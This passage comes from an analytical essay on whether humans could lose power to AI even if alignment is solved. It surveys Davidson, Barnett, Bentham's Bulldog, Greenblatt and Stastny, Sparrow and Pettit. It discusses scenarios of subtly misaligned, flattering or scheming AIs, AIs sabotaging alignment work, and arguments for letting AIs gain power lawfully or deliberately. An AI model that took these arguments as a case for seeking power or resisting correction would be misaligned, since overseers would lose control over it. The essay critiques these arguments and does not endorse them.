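He did think B would lose a lot if nobody had solved alignment. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. Without a delay, B wins half the time. If B pauses for a month to make its AI trustworthy, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month's work succeeds half the time, B's chance of winning with a loyal AI is 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6. In Greenblatt's view, people lose here because they can't get AI to obey without giving up too much, which is a different failure from losing influence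 while every AI obeys.

Some people might knowingly give up control if the terms were good. The same co-author imagines a deal in which someone is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI takes over her affairs and does as it pleases. People who refused such deals could fall behind rivals who accepted them. Greenblatt's argument from selfishness works best for people who care what happens after their hundred years end.

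### Whether loyal AIs make cooperation easier

Duvenaud isn't certain that personal AI representatives would fail. He thinks this depends on whether collective action problems, in which each party's best move leaves everyone worse off, get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might design a treaty that nobody could cheat on. But they might also race to make threats they could not withdraw, and a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of eventually losing its power.

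He extends his comparison of people with monkeys living beside a growing city by giving some of the monkeys humans who sincerely argue for them. These humans see what is happening, but they can't always make money as freely as humans who work for themselves, so they become a small and weak constituency. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

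The story shows that a perfectly loyal representative can still lose. But the monkeys never owned the city, whereas people would start out owning nearly all the machines. Davidson adds that hardly any of the human economy supplies monkeys with goods, while an AI economy would supply humans. The story also depends on the assumption that those who serve the monkeys earn less than those who don't. Greenblatt rejects that assumption for the two teams, so the story mostly illustrates the disagreement rather than settling it.

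### A few people in charge

Davidson thinks most people are at serious risk of losing power, and he accepts that this could happen without a coup. But he expects a small elite, like the ten owners in the invented country, to keep its power. He thinks this is more likely than everyone losing power.

Davidson guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those outcomes had a 20% chance, for instance, universal disempowerment with obedient AI would have a 2% chance, which isn't negligible. He made this judgment without a model, after a couple of days on the question, and called his notes "very rough". He also believes that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good and that people could respond to problems as they emerged, but his argument about power concentration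 doesn't depend on either belief.

Greenblatt said that the typical person shouldn't find his position reassuring. Someone without capital or political connections may gain little from knowing that a few humans are still in charge. But the distinction affects what to do. If the danger is concentrated power, spreading the ownership of AI would address much of it, but a society in which everyone owned shares could still suffer from the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

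### Davidson's case against himself

In the second half of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson tries to build the most convincing scenario he can in which everyone loses. His AIs serve people badly, though they don't seek power. About twenty leading companies and several rival blocs compete. People can get ahead of their neighbours by using AIs that divert some resources to their own worthless projects, and they adopt beliefs that excuse this. Some decide that nobody should judge what an AI values, while others say they don't care what happens in twenty years, or embrace successionism, the view that AI ought to replace humanity. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that keep more than 99% of the value for their own purposes.

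Leaders might try to stop this by treaty. But they would need their own AI to inspect the code and training data of a rival bloc's AI before they could trust it, and the rival wouldn't let in a foreign AI that it couldn't trust either.

Davidson finds the scenario coherent but doubts that culture would change so much. Large cultural changes often happen because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. He also doubts that AI would remain only slightly misaligned for years. Millions of AIs could research the problem, and if they were reasonably honest, they would probably make their successors more honest. If they sabotaged the work instead, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

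In his other scenario, researchers have solved alignment, but most people don't get truthful advisers. Companies could sell them, but flattering AIs sell better, because customers dislike an unwelcome truth immediately and benefit from it only years later. Governments also prefer AI that praises their motives. A company that won't admit what it is selling might use the same flattering system in its own offices, so even its managers wouldn't get the warnings a truthful adviser would give. A few people insist on honest AI and protect their own wealth, but if that is less than 1% of the total, they can't change much, and they lose any vote on how to use the rest.

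Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks that AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check its claims, that this honesty might carry over to other subjects, and that company employees would want the truth for themselves. But the scenario reveals a gap in his main argument, because even if solving alignment made truthful advisers possible, people would still have to choose them over more agreeable ones.

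### Human control as a policy

Some politicians and companies want to keep people in control deliberately, instead of relying on ownership and good advice. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should also be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Britain hopes to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the AI labs and presented the principles as the start of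 a conversation, according to the transcript that the MP who questioned him published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

The four guardrails deal mainly with AI that disobeys or that criminals misuse. If shareholders asked a company's AI to replace the last human managers and it did, the company could still satisfy all four. AI also can't yet be relied on to obey. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

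Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They argue that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They disagree with Davidson on the central point, warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*). They would therefore keep limits even on aligned AI, and relax them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

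They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. A lab that limits itself alone is in the same position as the city that refuses to let an AI run its finances.

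Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a smaller but more definite promise that day. Reece quotes him as saying that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays give people more time to study a model before relying on it, but they don't determine which decisions people will keep afterwards.

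In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI companies know people don't want to hand control to AI but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers no worse than handing over control is not building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman accept that option in principle, but in the same statement they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

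## The view that AI rule reached by consent would be good

Burnham, Altman and Brockman all want people to keep control of AI. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks how AIs would gain power matters more. He would consider it morally bad if they seized power through violence or other unlawful means. If they gained it by winning legal rights, selling their work and accepting jobs people offered them, he expects the result to be good, or at worst neutral, even if humans ended up with a tiny share of the world's wealth.

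Barnett's argument doesn't depend on AIs being wiser than people, just as a shopkeeper can deserve her profits without being wise. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, expects AIs to be wiser and wants humanity to deliberately hand them most of the important decisions. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

### Getting rich without robbing anyone

An AI accountant might save its fees and buy a small firm. If other AIs did the same, they might own most of the world's companies a century later. They would have stolen nothing, and everyone who sold a firm would have been happy with the price.

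Barnett thinks that calling this disempowerment, as many writers would, obscures an important difference. In an April 2024 comment on the paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he distinguished a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income but live very well, which may not be bad at all, from one in which they are poor and oppressed.

A reader asked him whether AIs would end up owning all the capital if they invested it better than people. Suppose people own 99% of the capital, AIs own 1%, and everyone reinvests what they earn. If people earn 5% a year and AIs earn 10%, AIs catch up after about 99 years. After 198 years people own about 1%, but that 1% is worth more than 15,000 times what they started with.

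That position would be comfortable as long as the things people need didn't become expensive just as quickly. Food and medicine might well get cheaper, but land might not, which would be a problem for the family living on an acre in Duvenaud's example.

Barnett (2024) wants the law to make this peaceful route available, and in *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving AI agents legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues for letting AIs hold property and make contracts, partly because they would then gain more from trade than from conflict.

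### Aristocrats and robots

Barnett asked, in a forum discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' work, whether the gradual and peaceful disempowerment of humanity might be good. He compared humanity to the aristocracy, which lost much of its influence through the Industrial Revolution, a change few people now regret. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, since the economy was growing, and a great many other people lived better.

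In another version of the argument, Barnett imagines aristocrats trying to stop industry to keep their rank. They might have kept it a few decades longer. But they were individuals with different interests, and some did very well as industrialists. Barnett thinks people could likewise profit from AI, come to see AIs as people too, and perhaps join them by uploading their minds to computers. He admits this view is extremely unpopular, and suspects eighteenth-century aristocrats would have disliked the equivalent view in their own time.

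Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats as a warning, because they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Both men could be right about the history. An earl whose rents stayed flat while mill owners grew rich had lost ground but still had enough to eat. The comparison is harder to apply to AI because the people who overtook him needed the same food and air, so a country that suited them also suited him. A machine economy might have much less need for a climate that can grow wheat.

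Barnett's other thought experiment removes most such differences. He proposed it in a July 2024 comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on when AIs would have reason to take over. He imagines robots that behave and feel happiness and pain exactly as humans do, and differ only in looking robotic and being made of silicon instead of carbon. Over time, they legally come to own the vast majority of the world's wealth. Barnett sees no more reason to worry about this than about some group of humans getting rich, since the robots would have the same moral worth and the same right to choose how to live.

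He then asks anyone who fears a peaceful takeover by real AIs to name the moral difference between the two cases. He argues that it can't simply be the risk of AIs turning on humans, because humans have committed genocide against other humans, or a difference in values, because China and the United States have different values too. He does accept that it would matter if the AIs couldn't feel anything. If such AIs built a civilisation across the galaxy, the future might be close to worthless, even if they had built it lawfully, but he doesn't think this is the most likely future.

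The robots make it hard to object to beings just because they are made of silicon. But the robots are identical to humans in every way that matters, so presumably they can't copy themselves as an AI can. A company could create a million AI workers in an afternoon, all with the same loyalties, and human rules about property and voting have never been applied to citizens whom an employer can manufacture. The ability to be copied has nothing to do with anyone's moral worth, and it would be just as troubling in humans.

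### Whether lawful means voluntary

One reader asked Barnett about a scenario in which AIs legally buy up farmland for other uses until, after months or years, many people can no longer provide for themselves. Barnett answered that it would be bad if a large fraction of humanity became destitute and died, whether AIs or humans caused it. He considers this unlikely because automation should create enough wealth to provide for everyone easily. People could live on dividends, interest, welfare, charity, help from relatives or the sale of assets. Some would still find work where customers prefer a human, perhaps in childcare.

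That list is less secure than it looks. Welfare and charity need somebody's continuing goodwill, and a family can sell its land only once.

Barnett replies to such worries that each person is already far weaker than everyone else combined. Hardly anyone fears that the rest of society will rob them, because the law protects them, and it could keep protecting people who live among stronger AIs. A critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. People have an advantage over those animals, because they would write the first laws and AIs would start out under them. However, Barnett expects AIs to hold most of the wealth eventually, and the wealthy usually have some say in which laws last.

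Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who discussed the robots with Barnett, thinks a future mostly run by AIs could well be desirable, but he still finds a nonviolent takeover alarming. AIs might decide that humans use too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means, cull their numbers, and keep a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett largely agreed that people shouldn't be indifferent to such possibilities and should try to make the future better.

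Cotton-Barratt also moved the question from the rights of AIs to the duties of those who make them. He imagines a crèche full of babies who, according to an oracle, will one day have enormous influence. Surely their carers should take more trouble than usual over their upbringing. A reader of *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, went further, arguing that it may be right to respect AIs once they exist but that this doesn't make it wise to create them. ​ 

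These objections seem stronger than the ones about farmland because the robot thought experiment doesn't answer them. Somebody decides what every real AI will be like, which isn't true of the robots in the thought experiment. Barnett also favours faster AI development because he expects medical breakthroughs to save billions of lives, but faster development leaves less time to shape what AIs will be like.

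In another thread under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Kokotajlo pressed Barnett on consent with two scenarios. In one, AIs invent an ideology so infectious that people willingly starve to support the robot economy. In the other, AIs bribe politicians to legalise the heat from their factories, then cover the ocean floor with factories until the seas boil. Barnett replied that it is very hard to tell propaganda from honest persuasion in speculative cases, and that he would count boiling the oceans as both violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo told him to suppose the AIs used legal lobbying instead of bribes, and noted that people don't usually describe pollution from coal companies as violence.

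Many lawful changes in history were not voluntary. Between about 1760 and 1830, the British Parliament passed many acts enclosing common land, and villagers who had grazed animals there lost the use of it whether they agreed or not. A defender could answer that England then led the Industrial Revolution and its people eventually grew much richer, but those results don't show that the villagers consented. Barnett's view would be easier to accept if he required real consent as well as legality, but it would then justify far fewer of the ways AIs might gain power.

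### The case for handing over on purpose

Bentham's Bulldog wrote his June 2026 essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He thinks people worry too much about whether a handoff to AI will happen and too little about what kind it will be. He would dread a world run by profit-seeking AIs with no moral aims, but he wants one run by AIs that reason carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions.

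He expects such AIs to be more virtuous than people, because evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, while developers can aim directly for compassion and honesty. He finds current models friendlier and more reflective than most people, and says he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. He also expects AIs to be better at handling the problems that superintelligence will bring, such as dividing the resources of space without wasting them in a race to claim them. AIs would also be faster, and some threats may need a response sooner than any human can give one.

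A model's politeness in conversation is weak evidence that it would rule virtuously, and developers can't yet reliably make a model act as they intend, let alone choose how virtuous it will be. The points about competence and speed don't depend on the AI being virtuous, but those abilities would make a bad AI ruler more dangerous as well as making a good one more useful.

Much of his case depends on how much better he thinks the future could be. He compares three worlds. In the first and best, AIs discover the correct moral theory and follow it. In the second, no correct theory exists, and AIs work out a compromise among reasonable views. The third continues roughly as now, with nobody aiming at any particular moral goal. He guesses that the second world would have less than a tenth of the first's value, and the third less than a tenth of the second's, or under 1% of the first's.

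The gaps are so large because moral theories disagree about enormous populations. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, so they might fill space with vast numbers of beings whose lives are barely worth living. Critical-level theorists count an extra life as good only if its welfare passes some threshold, so they could regard the same universe as worse than an empty one. Without a correct answer, he would have AIs decide as a parliament does. If half of humanity would become totalists after careful reflection, totalists would get half the seats.

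These fractions are guesses, as he says. Someone who thought ordinary human government would capture half of the available value would see much less to gain from a handoff and just as much to lose.

### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand over most critical decisions to the AIs of 2026. He sets six conditions.

| Condition | What he would look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden schemes, such as good behaviour in important situations where it could misbehave, or a reliable reading of its internal workings |
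| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, some views that people don't share, and professional philosophers who rate it above the best humans |
| No lock-in | A willingness to let its values change with new evidence, and no wish to make its present values permanent |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough skill for each decision it takes, and immense superiority to people before it takes most of them |
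| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work such as running a company, then a period in which people consult it on high-stakes decisions |

He acknowledges that current AIs don't meet the coherence condition. It could be hard even for later AIs to meet both that condition and the one against lock-in, because when an AI changes its mind about something important, an observer can't easily tell whether it had good reasons or its values drifted.

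It is also unclear who would check whether the conditions had been met. In the city's budget office, decisions passed to the AI because the staff stopped reading, and nobody checked. Bentham's Bulldog thinks even a gradual handoff would include some deliberate steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, and that people could insist on the conditions then. But the council in the example took its deliberate step, dropping the signature rule, only after years of signing whatever the AI recommended. By then it would have needed the AI's help to judge whether the AI was ready.

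### Who loses a vote

If AIs made nearly all the important decisions, most humans would lose whatever influence they have over those decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings, because he expects nearly all future minds to be digital, and they might have no rights under human rule. One of his preferred ways to hand over power is to give digital minds political rights. They would become so numerous that they would end up making most decisions, just as each generation takes over from the last without anyone organising a transfer.

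He uses a rough estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. On that figure, even a one-in-a-million chance of saving them from neglect would help a billion minds, on average, for every human who lost a say. But a one-in-a-million chance that digital minds would fare worse under AI rulers than under human ones would count just as heavily against his view. The estimate makes the choice of rulers more important, but it doesn't show which rulers would treat digital minds better.

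His next answer is a compromise in which humans would keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people don't have strong wishes about distant galaxies, so they might give up little that they care about. Someone who cares about particular things, such as preserving forests, and not about whatever else moral philosophy turns out to favour, could keep her forests even if wise AIs chose differently for other galaxies.

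He also doubts that people have a basic right to take part in decisions they know little about. Children can't vote, and nobody holds a referendum on cancer treatments. On this view, the quality of the decisions is what matters. Opponents think a person can be unfree under a ruler who decides well. He acknowledges that the question is controversial.

Bentham's Bulldog objects to the compromise of giving humans a veto, comparing it to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People would also tend to use the veto where they most needed advice, for instance if an AI told them to take the suffering of wild animals far more seriously. But the chess comparison relies on everyone agreeing about what it means to win. A government also has to choose its aims, and citizens who reason less well than their rulers may still know what they want from them.

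### What readers objected to

Readers of the essay asked how anyone could confirm that an AI was good at ethics. Answers in mathematics can be checked, but philosophers don't agree on population ethics, so there are no agreed answers to test an AI against. Bentham's Bulldog promised to deal with this in a later essay and stressed that he was claiming only that people should hand decisions to an AI if they have such assurance. This condition makes the claim easier to defend but less useful, since two people who accept it could still disagree completely about what to do in the next ten years.

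Another reader thought powerful companies and states would take control of the arrangement, because they can rewrite an AI's mind but not a voter's, and could produce millions of digital citizens to vote for their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs under a corporation's influence wouldn't be the virtuous ones he has in mind. The reader replied that an owner could build virtuous AIs, wait until they held office, and then use its access to change them. The essay suggests safeguards, including an international project to build the AIs. It also suggests requiring leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan, though this protects people only while the companies remain rivals.

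Another objection concerns what "aligned" means. If an AI is supposed to do what the people it serves want, it shouldn't follow a moral theory they reject, and many of them would say it isn't aligned if it does. Bentham's Bulldog's case depends on AI that pursues what is good. He argues that people have reason to want whatever they would want after wiser reflection, much as someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has reason to put it down. But the drinker already wants to live, while moral reflection might change a person's most basic wants. It is then less obvious why she should defer now to what she would want after reflecting.

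One sympathetic reader thought the essay should separate control over society from control over one's own life, because most people already have almost no influence on government and might live more freely than now under a benevolent AI ruler. The reader mainly worried that someone would have to solve alignment, and verify the solution, permanently.

### When delegation is rational

Herrmann and colleagues' model explained why a budget director might let a better-informed AI bet on tax receipts, but they also show how quickly the advantage of doing so can disappear. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 on average.

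Before choosing, Bob learns one of the values that isn't in the box, so he knows more than Alice. If he wanted exactly what she wants, he would leave the box shut whenever he had ruled out the 8, because the remaining values average −1. Delegating to him would then give Alice about 2.33 on average. But Bob's payoff from opening is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal probability. In the first case he opens every box, and in the second he opens one only if he has ruled out the −5. Delegating now gives Alice about 1.92 on average, so she does slightly better by choosing for herself.

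Shared values aren't enough either. An agent that wants the right things can still have worse information, and what it has access to also affects which decisions it faces. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical values and beliefs, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five. If each opens only the boxes worth opening, she gets 0.67 per box on average and he gets 1.9, because his two extra boxes are good ones. He could keep 1 per box as a fee and she would still gain by delegating to him. In a further case, Alice should delegate to someone who is trying to harm her, because the worst of his options is better for her than the best of her own.

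An AI's greater reach can also do harm. A city's AI might share all the director's aims and negotiate with a hundred other AIs at once. It could then receive ultimatums that nobody would have bothered to send to a slow human treasurer, and even its best reply might cost the city money. The director should compare the problems that she and the AI would each face, as well as the quality of their choices.

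The model also shows why success in one area is a poor guide to success in others. Suppose Alice can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she thinks rain is 50% likely. Her forecaster says either 60% or 40%, but she knows it is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means certain sunshine. If the ticket costs 45 cents, she would buy it every time, while the forecaster would buy it only when it is going to rain. If it costs 90 cents, neither would buy it. She doesn't lose by delegating at any price, so she should let the forecaster choose, even though she disagrees with its probabilities every day. Across a wide enough range of decisions, though, its underconfidence would eventually lead it to make a worse choice than hers.

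Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to make nearly every important decision. That is close to universal delegation, for which Herrmann and colleagues require near-perfect agreement. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that they measure success by the values of the person who delegates, while he aims to improve on those values. Someone who wants whatever is morally best could accept that reply, but someone with particular things to protect would have to rely on the compromise over the solar system.

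### Deferring only on urgent matters

Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research propose a narrower handover. AIs would build and align their successors, deal with urgent dangers such as engineered pandemics or rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions this requires. People would still make the long-run choices about values, including how to govern the Earth and what to do with the rest of the universe. The AIs would stay corrigible, meaning they would accept correction from some group of humans or an institution that humans ultimately run.

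The first AIs in charge wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were trustworthy and wise enough, they would make the next generation more so, and that generation would do the same. Greenblatt and Stastny call this a "Basin of Good Deference", since a ball that starts anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom. They are fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it is to get into. They would hand control to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming.

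Staying in the basin takes time because it requires work beyond making AIs more capable. If that work took three months and a company was one month ahead of its rivals, the AIs would have to gain another two months, perhaps by negotiating a slowdown. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AIs with a good start and about a month's lead would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, though they don't defend that figure in detail. They also say that deferring to AIs in a rush would pose huge risks and that getting more time first would be far better.

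Urgent decisions may not be separable from long-run ones. An AI that negotiates an end to an arms race might have to decide which governments keep their weapons, and that would shape how people govern the Earth for a long time. The proposal also doesn't settle which humans the AIs would answer to. One of its examples, a component of the US government, would suit Americans better than everyone else.

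### Committing in advance to defer

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues that human oversight can be a mistake even for single decisions. He says that people who use AI advice often mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice when it would help most. He argues that those who know this about themselves should commit in advance to follow the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If they don't, he thinks others may sometimes make the commitment for them.

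Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge 100 scans. Both are right on 95% of the 80 easy ones. On the 20 hard ones, the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor 50%. If she always follows the AI, she gets 76 + 16 = 92 right. If she mistakes half of the hard scans for easy ones and uses her own judgment on those as a safeguard for patients, she gets 76 + 5 + 8 = 89 right, which is three more errors than if she had always followed the AI.

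People can also defer to AI when they shouldn't. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost stopped participants from withholding judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them rely on it less and answer better, but they still withheld judgment far less often than people without the AI. Always deferring to the AI would have made things worse for them. Himmelreich's argument therefore needs separate evidence that the AI is better at the task, and someone who is bad at judging how hard a task is may also be bad at judging whether the AI is better at it.

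The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also starts from weak human oversight but recommends the opposite remedy. People learn to oversee a task by doing it, and AI now does it instead, so institutions should protect human skill. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) keeps a place for that skill by treating an AI's verdict as one reason among others, even if a very strong one. A doctor who knows that the patient moved during the scan has a reason to doubt the verdict that the AI may lack. Himmelreich would worry that she will find such reasons too easily. A hospital with good records of routine scans could check how often doctors were right to overrule the AI, but there would be very few comparable records for choices about how to run a country.

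### Trust too early, decisions too late

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, thinks leaders will probably hand over trust to AIs while the risks still outweigh the benefits, then keep humans in the loop long after their involvement mostly slows things down. For a while, AIs might control their own data centres and improve themselves, so they could take over if they tried, while problems they could solve wait for human approval. The group isn't confident in this forecast. It also notes that a gap between trusting AIs and taking humans out of the loop could be reasonable, since an honest AI may still have aims that differ from those of the people it works for.

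Leaders may have understandable reasons to trust AI early. Two countries in an arms race might both trust an AI to enforce a treaty even if they don't believe each other's promises. Greenblatt thinks it could even make sense to give up control while there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if every alternative is worse. Bentham's Bulldog allows the same exception to his condition on alignment. This exception is wide because a company or government in a race can nearly always claim that waiting would be worse.

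## The view that even a kind AI ruler would leave people unfree

Bentham's Bulldog judges an AI ruler by how well it decides. The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued since the 1990s that people under a kind and competent ruler can still be unfree, because the ruler could interfere in their lives whenever it liked. He had masters, husbands, employers and governments in mind, but other philosophers have since applied his argument to AI.

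### Freedom as having no master

Suppose a woman could become a nurse, a teacher or a baker, and she wants to be a nurse. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares three accounts of what would make her choice free. On Thomas Hobbes's account, she is unfree only if something stops her from becoming a nurse. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. On Berlin's own account, freedom as non-interference, all three jobs must be open to her, including the two she doesn't want.

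Pettit thinks Berlin's account of freedom still requires too little. If the law lets a husband forbid his wife to work, she isn't free even when he lets her become a nurse, because she needed his permission. Freedom as non-domination requires that her options be open and that nobody have the power to close them at will.

In a book of 1997 he defined domination by three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

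1. it has the capacity to interfere,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it or deceiving someone about it. Power is arbitrary if the people subject to it have no control over its use, even if that use is predictable.

The standard example is a slave whose master never interferes. If freedom is non-interference, he is largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* extends the example to a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and keep on his good side. The master interferes less and less, so by that definition the slave is becoming freer, though he has only become better at living with a master. On Pettit's account, he stays unfree until something reduces the master's power.

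Critics reply that non-domination is just an obscure name for being safe from interference. Pettit answers that a slave can be made safer in two ways, by improving the master's character or by reducing the master's power over him, and that only the second makes the slave freer. For centuries scholars wrote handbooks, called mirrors for princes, to improve rulers' characters. Much AI alignment research similarly tries to give a powerful agent good aims.

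The example is probably persuasive partly because people know that in real slavery, a kind master could die or go bankrupt and his slaves could end up with a cruel one. Without that risk, many people would still call the slave unfree, but perhaps with less conviction.

### Pets of a friendly master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970 about computers taking control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about this try to work out how to make AI friendly. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, thinks a friendly one would still be a disaster for human freedom. His argument has roughly these steps:

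1. People should want to be free.
2. A person is unfree if another agent could interfere in her choices at will and she could not effectively resist, whether or not it ever interferes.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices at will, and they could not effectively resist.
4. Making the AI friendly would change what it wanted to do, but not what it could do.
5. So even a friendly superintelligent AI would make people unfree, and they should not want one to exist.

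A dog with a loving owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligent AI, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. People would then fail Pettit's eyeball test for freedom, which citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

Unlike pets, people can say what they want and set terms in advance, so an AI might ask them for instructions and carry these out, as a civil service is supposed to. Sparrow replies that power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, by overthrowing it as a last resort. People might be unable to overthrow a superintelligent AI even if it listened to them for years.

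He also thinks it would not be enough to guarantee that the AI would never aim to harm anyone. People would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a system. Fixing its aims permanently would also be risky, since its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might produce a superintelligence has strong reason to halt it, and that working on friendly AI is a distraction. This step is weaker than the others, because a country that stopped alone might end up living under another country's AI, with no say in its design. He also allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, although the benefits would have to be spectacular. So he treats the loss of freedom as a very serious harm, but one that large enough benefits could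 outweigh.

The third step is about what an AI could do, so it concerns trust-handoff more than decision-handoff. An AI that makes every decision in a city doesn't dominate the residents if the council could easily dismiss it, but an AI that makes no decisions does dominate them if it could take over the city whenever it chose. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of governance assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable cognitive ability. That would not be true of a superintelligent ruler and the people it ruled.

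### Would a good God make people unfree?

Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) replies to Sparrow by putting God in the AI's place. The argument needs only a minimal God, at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI, who might never intervene in the world. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people could neither control nor overthrow him. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should not want God to exist. Anyone who would welcome a good God has to reject one of the premises.

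Luck accepts that a friendly AI would dominate people, but rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free. He describes two futures in which humanity grows rich and decadent with AI's help and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and the aliens die or lose their freedom. Luck prefers the second, in which the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. He thinks people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while a well-motivated agent is still able to interfere when that is right.

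His example shows that preventing domination can't always come first. It would be hard to tell the aliens that they had to die so that humans could remain their own masters. But the AI in his example steps in to protect others, which is much easier to justify than governing people's daily lives for their own good.

The comparison with God is less convincing. Luck borrows Richard Swinburne's account, in which God could not turn bad because his perfect goodness follows from his knowing everything and being free of irrational influences. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, says that even a virtuous dictator dominates people because his virtue could fail, through corruption or a moment of weakness. He grants that this complaint would lose its force if rulers could not lose their virtue, but he thinks it fantastical to suppose that any such rulers exist. A believer could therefore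 deny that God dominates anyone and still object to an AI ruler. Luck could reply that people would have no control over God even if he could not turn bad, but the argument would then depend more on what control is for.

Luck also compares friendly AI to parents, who have power over their children that nobody could remove completely without damaging family life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good answer to this kind of example, which is that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Children's rights reduced parents' arbitrary power and made childhood better, and the power that remains is a drawback of having families. Similarly, even if life with a friendly superintelligent AI were better overall, people would still have reason to want the same benefits from an AI with less power over them.

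So Luck's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks freedom outweighs everything else. He doesn't show that people would lose nothing of value by living under a friendly AI, and he says he isn't particularly confident that such an AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate them.

### Whether everyone already dominates everyone

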